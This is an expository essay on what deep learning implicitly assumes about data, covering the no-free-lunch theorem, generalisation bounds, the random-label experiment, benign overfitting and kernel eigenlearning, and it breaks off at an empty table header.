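# What deep learning assumes about the world: the unexplained inductive biases of neural networks

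## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to assume something about the world?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from examples. To tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer collects photographs labeled with the right answers and runs an algorithm that searches for a rule to fit them, rather than writing the rule herself. Deep learning is the form of machine learning that does this search with artificial neural networks, and it underlies almost all of today's prominent AI systems. Much the same methods have worked on images, language, proteins and board games.

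A set of examples never determines what happens in cases outside it. An algorithm that makes predictions about those cases has to favour some ways of extending the examples over others, and researchers call whatever makes it do so its *inductive bias*. The algorithm succeeds when the extension it favours matches the world. The bias is easy to state for many older methods, but nobody has yet stated it for neural networks, or identified the property of images, sentences and proteins that makes them so well suited to neural networks.

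### Learning from examples

In the basic setting, a true rule called the *target function* assigns an output to every input, such as "cat" or "dog" to every photograph. The learner receives *training data*, a finite list of inputs with their correct outputs, and returns a function called a *hypothesis*. The set of functions it can return is its *hypothesis class*. Researchers then evaluate the hypothesis on *test data*, examples kept out of training, because a program that only stored its training examples would reproduce them perfectly but be useless on other inputs. *Generalisation* means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data.

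Fitting a straight line to points on a graph is learning in this sense. The hypothesis class is the set of all lines, and two adjustable numbers, the slope and the intercept, determine each line. A neural network computes a function with many more adjustable numbers, called *weights*, sometimes billions of them. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Changing the weights generally changes the function that the network computes.

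*Gradient descent* is the standard way of finding weights that fit the training data. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on that data are from the correct ones. The algorithm starts from random weights, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Each step is w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss L and the small number η sets the length of the step. Mathematicians can prove that gradient descent reaches the minimum when the loss is bowl-shaped (convex). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the algorithm could in principle get stuck where the loss is still high, but in practice it usually reaches a low enough loss.

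The hypothesis class of a neural network can mean every function that some setting of the weights computes, or only the functions that gradient descent actually reaches. The second set is much smaller.

### What a bias is

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins, in their 1995 survey of the field, quote it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. The definition is deliberately broad and covers biases in the hypothesis class, the search method and the way the programmer encoded the inputs.

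Riddle's (1998) course notes define a learner's inductive bias more narrowly, in logical terms, as a minimal set of assertions from which, together with the training data, the learner's guesses can be deduced. An early method called Candidate-Elimination keeps track of every hypothesis in its class that still fits the data. The only assertion it needs is that the target function is in the class. If that is true, then whenever the surviving hypotheses agree about a new input, their shared answer must be right. Otherwise, their answer may be wrong. So although an algorithm holds no opinions, it can assume something about the world, in the sense that its guesses are correct if the target meets some condition.

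The bluntest bias is a restriction of the class. Someone who fits a straight line has ruled out every curve before looking at the data, and if the target is a curve, more data will not help. A *soft bias* excludes nothing. It ranks the hypotheses, so that the learner takes a less favoured one only when the data demand it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with polynomials. Take f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … up to some high power, and choose the coefficients to minimise

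misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The penalty on a coefficient grows with the power of its term. When the data lie on a straight line, countless high-order polynomials pass through all the points, but the learner fits the line because it has the smallest penalty. When the data follow a more complicated curve, a line fits badly enough to outweigh the penalty, so the learner uses higher powers. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with such a penalty on three problems of differing complexity, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every size of training set. It is still biased, and the reverse penalty would suit a target with large high-order coefficients and small low-order ones.

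A *prior* assigns a weight to every hypothesis before any data come in, and Bayes's rule then combines those weights with the evidence. Both sorts of bias can be written as priors. A restriction is a prior that gives zero weight to every hypothesis outside the class. Wilson's penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on each coefficient with standard deviation 1/√(2γʲ), which for γ = 2 is about 0.7 for the constant term and 0.02 for the coefficient of x¹⁰. But a learner can also have a soft bias without anyone having chosen a prior for it, because its search tends to end at some hypotheses rather than others.

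### The no-free-lunch theorem

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer established in the 1990s, shows that a learner needs a bias as well as data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for m of the inputs, with m smaller than n. Then exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with what it has seen, and at any unseen input, each of the k outputs is the value of exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

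The proof treats a function as a table with n rows, one for each input, and one output in each row. The data fix m rows. Each of the other n − m rows can independently hold any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ tables fit the data. Choosing an output for one unseen input fixes one more row and leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ tables, whichever output is chosen.

All these functions would have produced the same training data, so a learner that works from the data must make the same prediction under all of them. That prediction is correct for one in k of the functions. Averaged over all targets, any learner therefore scores 1/k on unseen inputs, the same as random guessing.

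Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which all prediction methods do equally well across the possible histories. Someone eats oatmeal on three successive mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. A method that expects the past to repeat itself therefore has the same record as one that expects the opposite.

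An example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows how this affects ordinary intuitions about simplicity. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner observes that f\*(4) = 4, f\*(8) = 8 and f\*(11) = 11, and must predict f\*(0). Each of the 16 unobserved inputs could have any of the 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Exactly 19¹⁵ of these, about 15 quintillion, give each possible value of f\*(0).

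Most people will answer 0, having in mind the identity function f₁(x) = x. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic modulo 19 (keep only the remainder after division by 19). The product vanishes at the three observed points, so f₂ fits just as well. Multiplied out it is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, and its value at 0 is 9.

The identity f₁ and the cubic f₂ can each be placed in a class of 361 functions. f₁ is one of the 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, and f₂ is one of the 361 functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In either class, two observations determine a₁ and a₀, and the remaining observation is a check, which both functions pass. The identity comes from a smaller class only if f₂ is counted among all 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. The choice of class matters because finding a function that fits is less impressive the more functions one had to choose from.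 Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the class around f₂ looks like cheating, since they built it from the data. That is a fair complaint against anyone who adopts the class after seeing the data, but not against someone who assumed it from the start. To that person, f₂ would look as well confirmed as f₁ does to everyone else, and the observations give no reason to prefer either starting point.

Of the 130,321 polynomials in the larger class, those that fit the data have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), one for each c from 0 to 18. At x = 0 this equals 9c modulo 19, which takes each of the 19 possible values once as c varies. Restricting a learner to this class therefore cuts the candidates from 288 quintillion to 19 but gives no information about f\*(0). Assuming a low degree is also not a safe rule in general. The function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten is easy to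 describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

A statistician who tries to stay neutral by giving all 19¹⁹ functions equal prior weight is assuming that observed outputs carry no information about the outputs at unseen inputs. After any number of observations, every answer at an unseen input still has probability 1/19.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, stated the result as a comparison between algorithms. If algorithms are scored only on inputs outside the training set, and each answer counts as either right or wrong, then for any algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which A beats B as targets on which B beats A. This is true even when A is cross-validation, the common practice of holding back part of the data and choosing the method that does better on it, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses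 the method that does worse. Under squared error, however, Wolpert (1995), a working paper with the same result, notes that some algorithms do beat others without any assumption about targets. In the 19-number example, always guessing 9 at an unseen input gives an average squared error of 30 over all targets, while always guessing 0 gives 111. Guessing 9 does better only because 9 is the middle of the scale, not because of anything in the observations.

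### What the theorem leaves open

These results average over every possible function, and there is little reason to think that the world resembles that average. Nearly all of these functions are noise. If one chose a labelling of photographs uniformly at random from all possible labellings, two photographs that differed in a single pixel would have unrelated labels. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, for whom the uniform average defines a universe in which learning is impossible. It is neither surprising nor very worrying that all learners perform equally well in such a universe. Wolpert studied what one can prove without assumptions about targets, and did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

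Wolpert held that the burden of proof lies with anyone who departs from weighting all possible situations evenly, since one could choose weights that favour algorithm A as easily as weights that favour algorithm B. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that even weighting is itself a strong assumption, which Wolpert has not justified. Without that assumption, it is still true that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This weaker statement is the one that matters for deep learning, because it implies that a network that succeeds on photographs owes its success partly to something about photographs.

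### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that even if every learner has a bias and no bias is safe everywhere, choosing an algorithm need not be a matter of taste. On their account, many standard methods take a model as input along with the data. The model is a hypothesis class or a prior that expresses what the user is prepared to assume about the problem. The method itself is generic, so the bias comes from the user's choice of model.

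One of their main examples is empirical risk minimisation, which returns whichever hypothesis in a class F makes the fewest errors on the training data. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the returned hypothesis has an expected error rate at most √(log|F| / 2n) above that of the best hypothesis in F, whatever the source is. The same mathematics shows that the perverse method of returning the hypothesis with the *most* training errors ends up close to the worst in F. This is a reason to prefer the ordinary method that does not require a general belief that the world is favourable to learning. The two methods still tie under the even average, but only because, with enough data to make the bound small, the best and worst hypotheses in F are both expected to do about as well as a coin toss.

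The user gets a conditional guarantee. If F contains nothing close to the target, the method finds only the best of the poor options in F. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) returns to this analysis and states that a method can be justified relative to a model, but not absolutely, for every situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this limit and treat the choice of model as part of the old philosophical problem of induction.

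They also adopt the philosopher Elliott Sober's warning that, although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that all of them need the same one. On this view, a weather forecaster and a radiologist each rely on assumptions about their own subject, and it is a mistake to look for a general principle of uniformity behind both.

### An assumption that nobody has written down

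Deep learning fits this scheme badly, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede. Formally, the user supplies a hypothesis class, the set of functions that the chosen network can compute. But that class can represent practically any continuous function, so choosing it assumes very little. Training usually continues until the error on the training data is zero. A vast number of weight settings achieve this but can produce different outputs on other data, so how the network generalises depends on which one gradient descent reaches. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find "no crisp separation" here between the bias and the algorithm. The user chooses the number of layers and the step size largely because similar choices worked before, and never writes down a model of photographs.

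For any network, the statement "the target is whatever function this network computes once it has trained on these data" meets the logical definition of bias, because the network's answers follow from it. But the statement explains nothing, since the only way to find out which targets satisfy it is to run the training. An informative statement would describe the targets without referring to the network or its training, as "the target is a straight line" does.

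Vanessa Kosoy is a researcher who hopes to combine a future theory of deep learning with a general mathematical theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says that the theory of older methods such as support vector machines is basically solved, and that mathematicians know what these methods can learn and under which conditions. She sees two ways to describe the success of neural networks. Perhaps the real world has particular properties that make it learnable, or perhaps the networks are in effect learning some underlying hypothesis class that captures much of the world. Nobody has a mathematical description of that class. Petillo sums up that deep learning assumes certain things about the world and works fairly well, but that it is "not really clear what it's assuming", and Kosoy agrees.

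Kosoy also argues that the missing property should be general and have a simple mathematical description, because the same approach works on text, audio and images. She speculates that it has to do with compositionality, the fact that we can often describe the world as made of parts. Her expectation of a general property is in some tension with Sober's warning. Success across many domains is some evidence for a common property, but Kosoy also describes how engineers found the details of their networks by trial and error, and a collection of separate recipes, each with its own local assumption, could succeed just as broadly. Her argument is stronger the less these recipes differ. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that designs with less built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks, which suit images in particular, and this somewhat supports Kosoy's view.

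Wilson thinks people exaggerate the mystery. He argues that a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft bias towards simple solutions should be expected to generalise, whether or not it consists of neural networks, and that decades-old theory already covers this. He may well be right about how an enormous class can avoid just fitting chance patterns in its training data. But we still need to know which functions count as simple for a neural network, and in the 19-number example the result depended entirely on that.

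The puzzle is really three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

- What does the network prefer? "Prefer" is shorthand here: of all the functions that fit the training data, which does training tend to reach? Researchers can study this with invented targets, or with mathematics alone.
- What are the data like? This concerns photographs, sentences and proteins, and it would have an answer if nobody had ever built a neural network.
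- Why do the preference and the data match?

Which functions a network tends to learn and what structure the world has are separate questions, and progress on one is easy to mistake for progress on the other. A proof that networks find low-degree polynomials before high-degree ones would leave open whether the labels of photographs behave at all like low-degree polynomials. Even if someone established that images consist of parts within parts, networks might still succeed on them for some other reason.

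Even if we knew both the preference and the structure of the data, the match between them could have more than one explanation. Engineers tried many designs and kept those that worked, so the match may be a result of selection. It may also have a deeper source, for instance if physical processes and layered networks both build complicated results out of simple steps. Selection alone would explain why the designs work well on problems engineers have already tried, but not why they should work well on the next one, because, as Ebtekar and colleagues prove, the no-free-lunch count applies equally when the "examples" are whole past problems.

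## Why do generalisation bounds not reveal the assumption?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a learner's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. Researchers have proved many such bounds, including some for language models with billions of weights. The bounds explain a good deal about why large networks need not overfit, but they are compatible with almost any assumption about the world. So although no learner generalises without a bias, even a bound tight enough to explain a network's low test error does not identify the network's bias.

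### Uniform convergence

If someone picks a function before seeing any data, its error rate on a large random sample will be close to its error rate in general, for the same reason that a poll of a few thousand voters closely matches the views of the whole electorate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the function's true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).

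But a learner picks its function after seeing the data, and if it has enough functions to choose from, some will fit the sample by luck. *Uniform convergence* means that training error and true error are close for every function in the hypothesis class, so they are close for whichever one the learner picks. In a class of |F| functions, the chance that any function's true error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most |F|·exp(−2nt²), which is tiny once the sample size n is large compared with log|F|. A small class therefore keeps training and true error close, though both may be high.

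Infinite classes need another measure of size. The *VC dimension* is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2ᵈ possible yes-or-no labellings from functions in the class. With n training examples, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(d log n / n). *Rademacher complexity* measures how closely, on average, the best function in the class matches random labels of +1 and −1. It is near 1 for a class that can match any labels and near 0 for a very rigid class. Both numbers describe the whole class, regardless of which function the learner picks.

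### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this kind of explanation fails for ordinary image classifiers. They trained standard networks on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (1,281,167 in 1,000 classes), then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

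| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, 1 hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
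| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which are designed for images. When trained on random labels, all the networks learned the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test set. Training took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had shuffled or replaced with noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

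For the small Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The network, images and training method are the same, so nothing that depends on these alone can explain why the gap is small with true labels. This rules out the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the full class as explanations. A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near 1, and the resulting bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it allows an error of 100% or more. *Uniform stability* is also ruled out, because it is a property of the algorithm that doesn't depend on the labels: the most the learner's output can change when one training example is changed.

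Zhang and colleagues also tested explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting. These include penalising large weights (weight decay), switching off random units during training (dropout), and adding altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network scored 89.05% with image cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% without them. The difference was larger on ImageNet, 77.84% against 59.80%, but even the lower score is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay. Regularisation therefore helps, but it is neither necessary for generalisation nor enough to guarantee it.

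They also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. They map each input to a different number, sort the numbers, and give each input a hidden unit that outputs zero until just below that input's number and then rises. Each unit changes the output only at its own input and at those with larger numbers, so they can set the units' weights in order, making each label correct without disturbing the earlier ones.

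The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training finds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". They considered one candidate, the norm (overall size) of the weights. In a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent started from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm. Such a model had a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Preprocessing the images with a standard filter halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

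### Bounds that get worse with more data

After this experiment, theorists tried to shrink the class to the functions that training reaches. Many of their bounds depend on the norms of the trained weights or on how far the weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether such bounds fall, as test error does, when the network is trained on more data. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes m, updating the weights after each example. They stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin.

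Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the bounds themselves grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error would drop to about 37% of its earlier value while the bounds would rise almost fivefold. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples, so they do not always fail this way. But a bound that can rise with more data under ordinary training is not a good explanation of why more data help.

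Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no refinement of uniform convergence can work. They constructed linear classifiers and wide networks whose test error after gradient descent is at most a small ε. They shrank the class as far as possible, to the functions with test error at most ε that gradient descent returns on some training set. Even for this class, uniform convergence gives a bound of at least 1 − ε.

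This can happen even though every function in the class is good, because the usual two-sided form of uniform convergence also requires that no function do much *worse* on the training sample than on new data. In these examples, for a typical sample, the class contains a function that is nearly always right on new data but wrong on almost all of that sample. Nagarajan and Kolter describe such functions as having simple decision boundaries with "microscopic complexities". Ebtekar and colleagues object that a guarantee for the learner requires only that true error not exceed training error by much, and that this theorem cannot extend to that one-sided version. The objection weakens the result, though Nagarajan and Kolter also derive nearly vacuous guarantees in their settings for PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one-sided form. They do not claim that uniform convergence fails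 for networks trained with weight decay.

### Searching for a measure that predicts generalisation

A less ambitious approach is to look for any measurable property of a trained network that predicts its generalisation gap, whether or not a theorem supports the prediction. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls such a property a complexity measure and quotes an earlier definition on which "lower complexity should often imply smaller generalization gap". That definition comes from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these measures. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the training settings, and tested more than 40 measures on them. Some measures failed surprisingly badly and others showed promise. Even if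 a measure ranks these networks correctly, its success might depend on the image data used to train them.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Michael Gastpar and colleagues, proves that for models with many more parameters than training examples, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned function is uniformly tight. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all sources of data. If the bound may also depend on the algorithm, there is a trade-off, because no bound is uniformly tight for an algorithm that does well on certain sources of data.

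The first result is closely related to the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly. The true labels might agree with the network everywhere, or only on the training examples and be random elsewhere. The training data and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any number computed from them is too, although the true errors are very different. A bound can still be tight for some sources of data and loose for others, but choosing the sources for which it should be tight requires an assumption.

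### The Occam bound

Wilson replies that a precise formal measure of simplicity had existed for decades. Instead of counting the functions in the class, one chooses a prior, with a weight P(h) for each hypothesis h and a total weight of at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where test error means the expected error rate on new examples from the same source. This is often called the Occam bound. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis separately but allows h to break its limit with probability P(h)δ, which is larger for hypotheses with more weight. Setting exp(−2nt²) = P(h)δ and solving for t gives the square root above. The probabilities of failure add up to at most δ, however many hypotheses there are.

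A convenient choice is P(h) = 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of h in bits under a code fixed in advance. The logarithms are natural, so log 1/P(h) is 0.693K. In practice, researchers train a network, compress it and use the size of the compressed file in bits as K.

With n = 1.2 million, roughly the size of ImageNet, and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits gives a numerator of 69,315 + 3 and a denominator of 2.4 million. The square root is 0.17, so test error is at most about 17 percentage points above training error. The bound reaches 100 points, and so becomes vacuous, at about 3.5 million bits, or 430 kilobytes. At 10 million bits, it is 170 points.

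Unlike the VC dimension, the Occam bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes take about 166,000 bits to write down, and a network that reproduces them all can almost never be described in fewer, because the labels can be recovered from the network and the images. With 50,000 examples, the bound is vacuous once the description reaches about 144,000 bits. For a network trained on true labels, the bound is informative only if the network can be compressed below that length. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million weights, which take about 53 million bits at ordinary precision, so it would have to be compressed more than 350-fold.

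*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from a single hypothesis to a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. The term log 1/P(h) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which saves the bits needed to specify each weight precisely.

Wilson traces how these bounds became useful for neural networks. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with many more weights than training examples. The bound was non-vacuous on the true MNIST labels but vacuous on noisy ones. Nagarajan and Kolter note that early bounds of this kind held only for compressed, randomised or otherwise altered networks. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues used compression to prove, with 95% confidence, that a model with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10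 images.

Lotfi and colleagues then extended the method to language models, which took extra work because the usual loss for predicting text has no upper limit and neighbouring words are not independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) later gave non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights without first compressing the models into a smaller space of weights. Some of these bounds get tighter as models grow, because a larger trained model can have a shorter description than a smaller one. Finzi and colleagues' bounds also reproduce the Chinchilla scaling laws, an observed pattern in how a language model's loss falls as its size and training text increase. Wilson is a co-author of all this work from 2022 onwards. Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) cite several of these results as positive signs but still consider it unclear whether such explanations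 apply to practical networks.

### Benign overfitting and double descent

Wilson argues more broadly that the supposedly strange behaviour of neural networks also occurs in much simpler models. One example is *benign overfitting*, in which a model that can fit noise perfectly still predicts well on data with real structure. This conflicts with a warning Wilson quotes from a widely used textbook, that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

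Wilson reproduces the effect with his penalised polynomial, using order 150 and γ = 2. It fits curves such as x + cos(πx) reasonably well and can also pass through points that are pure noise. He then repeats Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. As in their experiment, the model fits every altered CIFAR-10 label and gets gradually worse on the test set as the number of altered labels rises.

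In *double descent*, test error first falls as a model gets more parameters, then rises as the model begins to overfit, and then falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Work by Belkin and colleagues in 2019 made it well known in machine learning, but Wilson traces it to papers by physicists from 1989. He shows it for a convolutional network of increasing width and for a linear model in which every feature is the correct answer plus independent random noise.

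The linear case shows why the second descent happens. When the number of features d is close to the number of examples n, essentially only one set of weights fits the training data exactly, and those weights tend to be large and of both signs because they have to reproduce the training answers from noisy features. When d is much larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly, and least squares picks the one with the smallest norm. This spreads the weight thinly over all the features, roughly averaging them, so most of the noise cancels.

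These examples are good evidence that neither effect is peculiar to deep learning. They are less helpful for finding what a neural network assumes, because Wilson chose both the preference and the data in each. Averaging works in the linear model because every feature is a noisy copy of the answer, and the polynomial does well on curves that suit its penalty. For a network trained on photographs, nobody specified the preference or the properties of the photographs that match it.

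### What the bounds leave open

The Occam bound applies to a network after training. If the network is compressible and accurate on its training data, it will probably be accurate on new data too. But the theorem does not imply that training will find such a network, or that one exists for a given problem. If training on ImageNet had produced only incompressible networks, the theorem would still have been true, but the bound would have been vacuous.

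The weighting P is also not the network's own bias. Wilson stresses that the bound holds for any P fixed in advance, even if the learner doesn't use it and it gives the truth little weight. A poor choice of P only makes the bound looser, so a valid bound is not evidence that P describes the network's bias.

The standard bounds measure how narrow a learner's bias is, but Ebtekar and colleagues show how little they depend on which functions the learner favours. Given any class of yes-or-no classifiers and any fixed function f, however erratic, one can reverse every classifier's answer wherever f answers yes. The new class may be useless on real photographs, but its VC dimension is the same, because it can label a set of inputs in every possible way exactly when the old class could. Adding the same function to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged, since the extra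 term averages to zero against random labels. Transforming P and Q together leaves a PAC-Bayes bound on the gap unchanged. These results generalise the 19-number example, where the straight lines and the odd-looking cubics formed classes of equal size.

A small Occam bound on real photographs shows that some function with a short description labels them well. That is a fact about photographs and does not hold for random labels. But there can be as many as 2^100,000 functions with descriptions of 100,000 bits, and nearly all of them are useless for recognising cats. The bound also depends on the code used to measure description length.

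Wilson's best answer is to fill the missing step with empirical claims. He cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who argue that trained networks, especially large ones, tend towards functions with short programs, and that real-world data tend to have short descriptions too. If both claims are right, the networks' bias matches the world because it favours the compressible structure that real-world data tend to have. Wilson also suggests why larger networks might have a stronger bias. As the number of weights grows, solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights may take up a growing share of all the settings that fit the data, and such solutions are easier to compress. This proposal about what deep learning assumes goes well beyond the bounds, which establish neither the networks' bias nor the compressibility of real-world data. Wilson calls the reason for the stronger compression bias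 of larger models "a fascinating open question".

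## What does a complete answer look like where one exists?

Kernel regression is an older learning method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Given the measure of similarity and the distribution of inputs, mathematicians can rank functions by how easily the method learns them and predict how test error will fall with more training examples. These predictions change when useless functions replace useful ones, whereas generalisation bounds can stay the same. The same predictions also apply to some neural networks, because a very wide network trained in a particular way becomes a case of kernel regression.

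### Kernels and eigenfunctions

A *kernel* is a fixed function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and is close to 0 for inputs much further apart than σ. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f̂(x) = Σⱼ aⱼK(x, xⱼ), where the weights aⱼ are fitted to the training outputs. A *ridge* parameter δ controls how loosely f̂ fits the training data, and at δ = 0 the fit is exact.

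An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a function φ that keeps its shape under similarity-weighted averaging:

average over x′ of K(x, x′)φ(x′) = λφ(x).

The number λ is its *eigenvalue*. With a Gaussian kernel, smooth functions tend to have large eigenvalues, because they take similar values at similar inputs and the average preserves those values. If a function oscillates quickly, its positive and negative values nearly cancel in the average, and λ is small. The average runs over the input distribution, so the eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and the inputs but not on the labels.

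One can scale the eigenfunctions so that each has an average square of 1, and choose them so that the average product of any two is 0. The target is then a sum f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ. Each eigenfunction is a *mode*, and vᵢ² measures how much of the target lies in it. In these terms, kernel regression chooses coefficients v̂ᵢ for its own function f̂ that minimise

Σⱼ (f̂(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + δ Σᵢ v̂ᵢ²/λᵢ.

Wilson's penalised polynomial had the same form, with a penalty that grew with the power of each term. Here the penalty grows as the eigenvalue shrinks, so a coefficient on a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 is penalised 100 times as much as the same coefficient on a mode with eigenvalue 1. When many functions fit the data, the method uses the modes with large eigenvalues as much as possible. As δ approaches zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest penalty.

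Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel is K = 9aa′ + bb′. The eigenfunctions are a, with eigenvalue 9, and b, with eigenvalue 1. The learner is trained on one example, the input (1, 1) with output 1, and fits it exactly. Any function v̂₁a + v̂₂b with v̂₁ + v̂₂ = 1 fits the example, and the penalty v̂₁²/9 + v̂₂² is smallest at 0.9a + 0.1b.

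The example fits the targets f = a and f = b equally well. If the target is a, the learner's mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it is b, the error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. In effect, the learner assumes that the target lies mostly in a.

### Learnability and test error

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate the average error in each mode for any number of training examples. They found that one more example removes a larger percentage of the error from a mode with a large eigenvalue than from a mode with a small one. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put equivalent results into a simpler form. They define the *learnability* Lᵢ of a mode as, in effect,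 the share of its coefficient that the learner recovers, averaged over training sets. With n examples,

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ), where κ is the positive number that makes Σᵢ Lᵢ + δ/κ = n.

The number κ works as a soft threshold. The learner recovers modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and modes far below it hardly at all. As n grows, κ falls, so it passes the large eigenvalues first. The test error is approximately

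n / (n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²],

where ε² is the variance of any noise in the outputs. The bracket contains the part of the target that the learner misses on average, plus the noise. The factor in front is greater than 1 and accounts for how much the learned function varies from one training set to another.

For the two-mode example with n = 1 and δ = 0, the condition on κ is 9/(9 + κ) + 1/(1 + κ) = 1, which gives κ = 3. The learnabilities are 9/12 = 0.75 and 1/4 = 0.25. The factor in front is 1/(1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625) = 2.67, so the average error is 2.67 × 0.25² = 0.17 if the target is a and 2.67 × 0.75² = 1.5 if it is b. With δ = 0 and no noise, a second example would determine both coefficients, so the table uses δ = 1 to show more gradual learning.

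| Training examples | κ | Learnability of a | Learnability of b | Test error if target is a | Test error if target is b |
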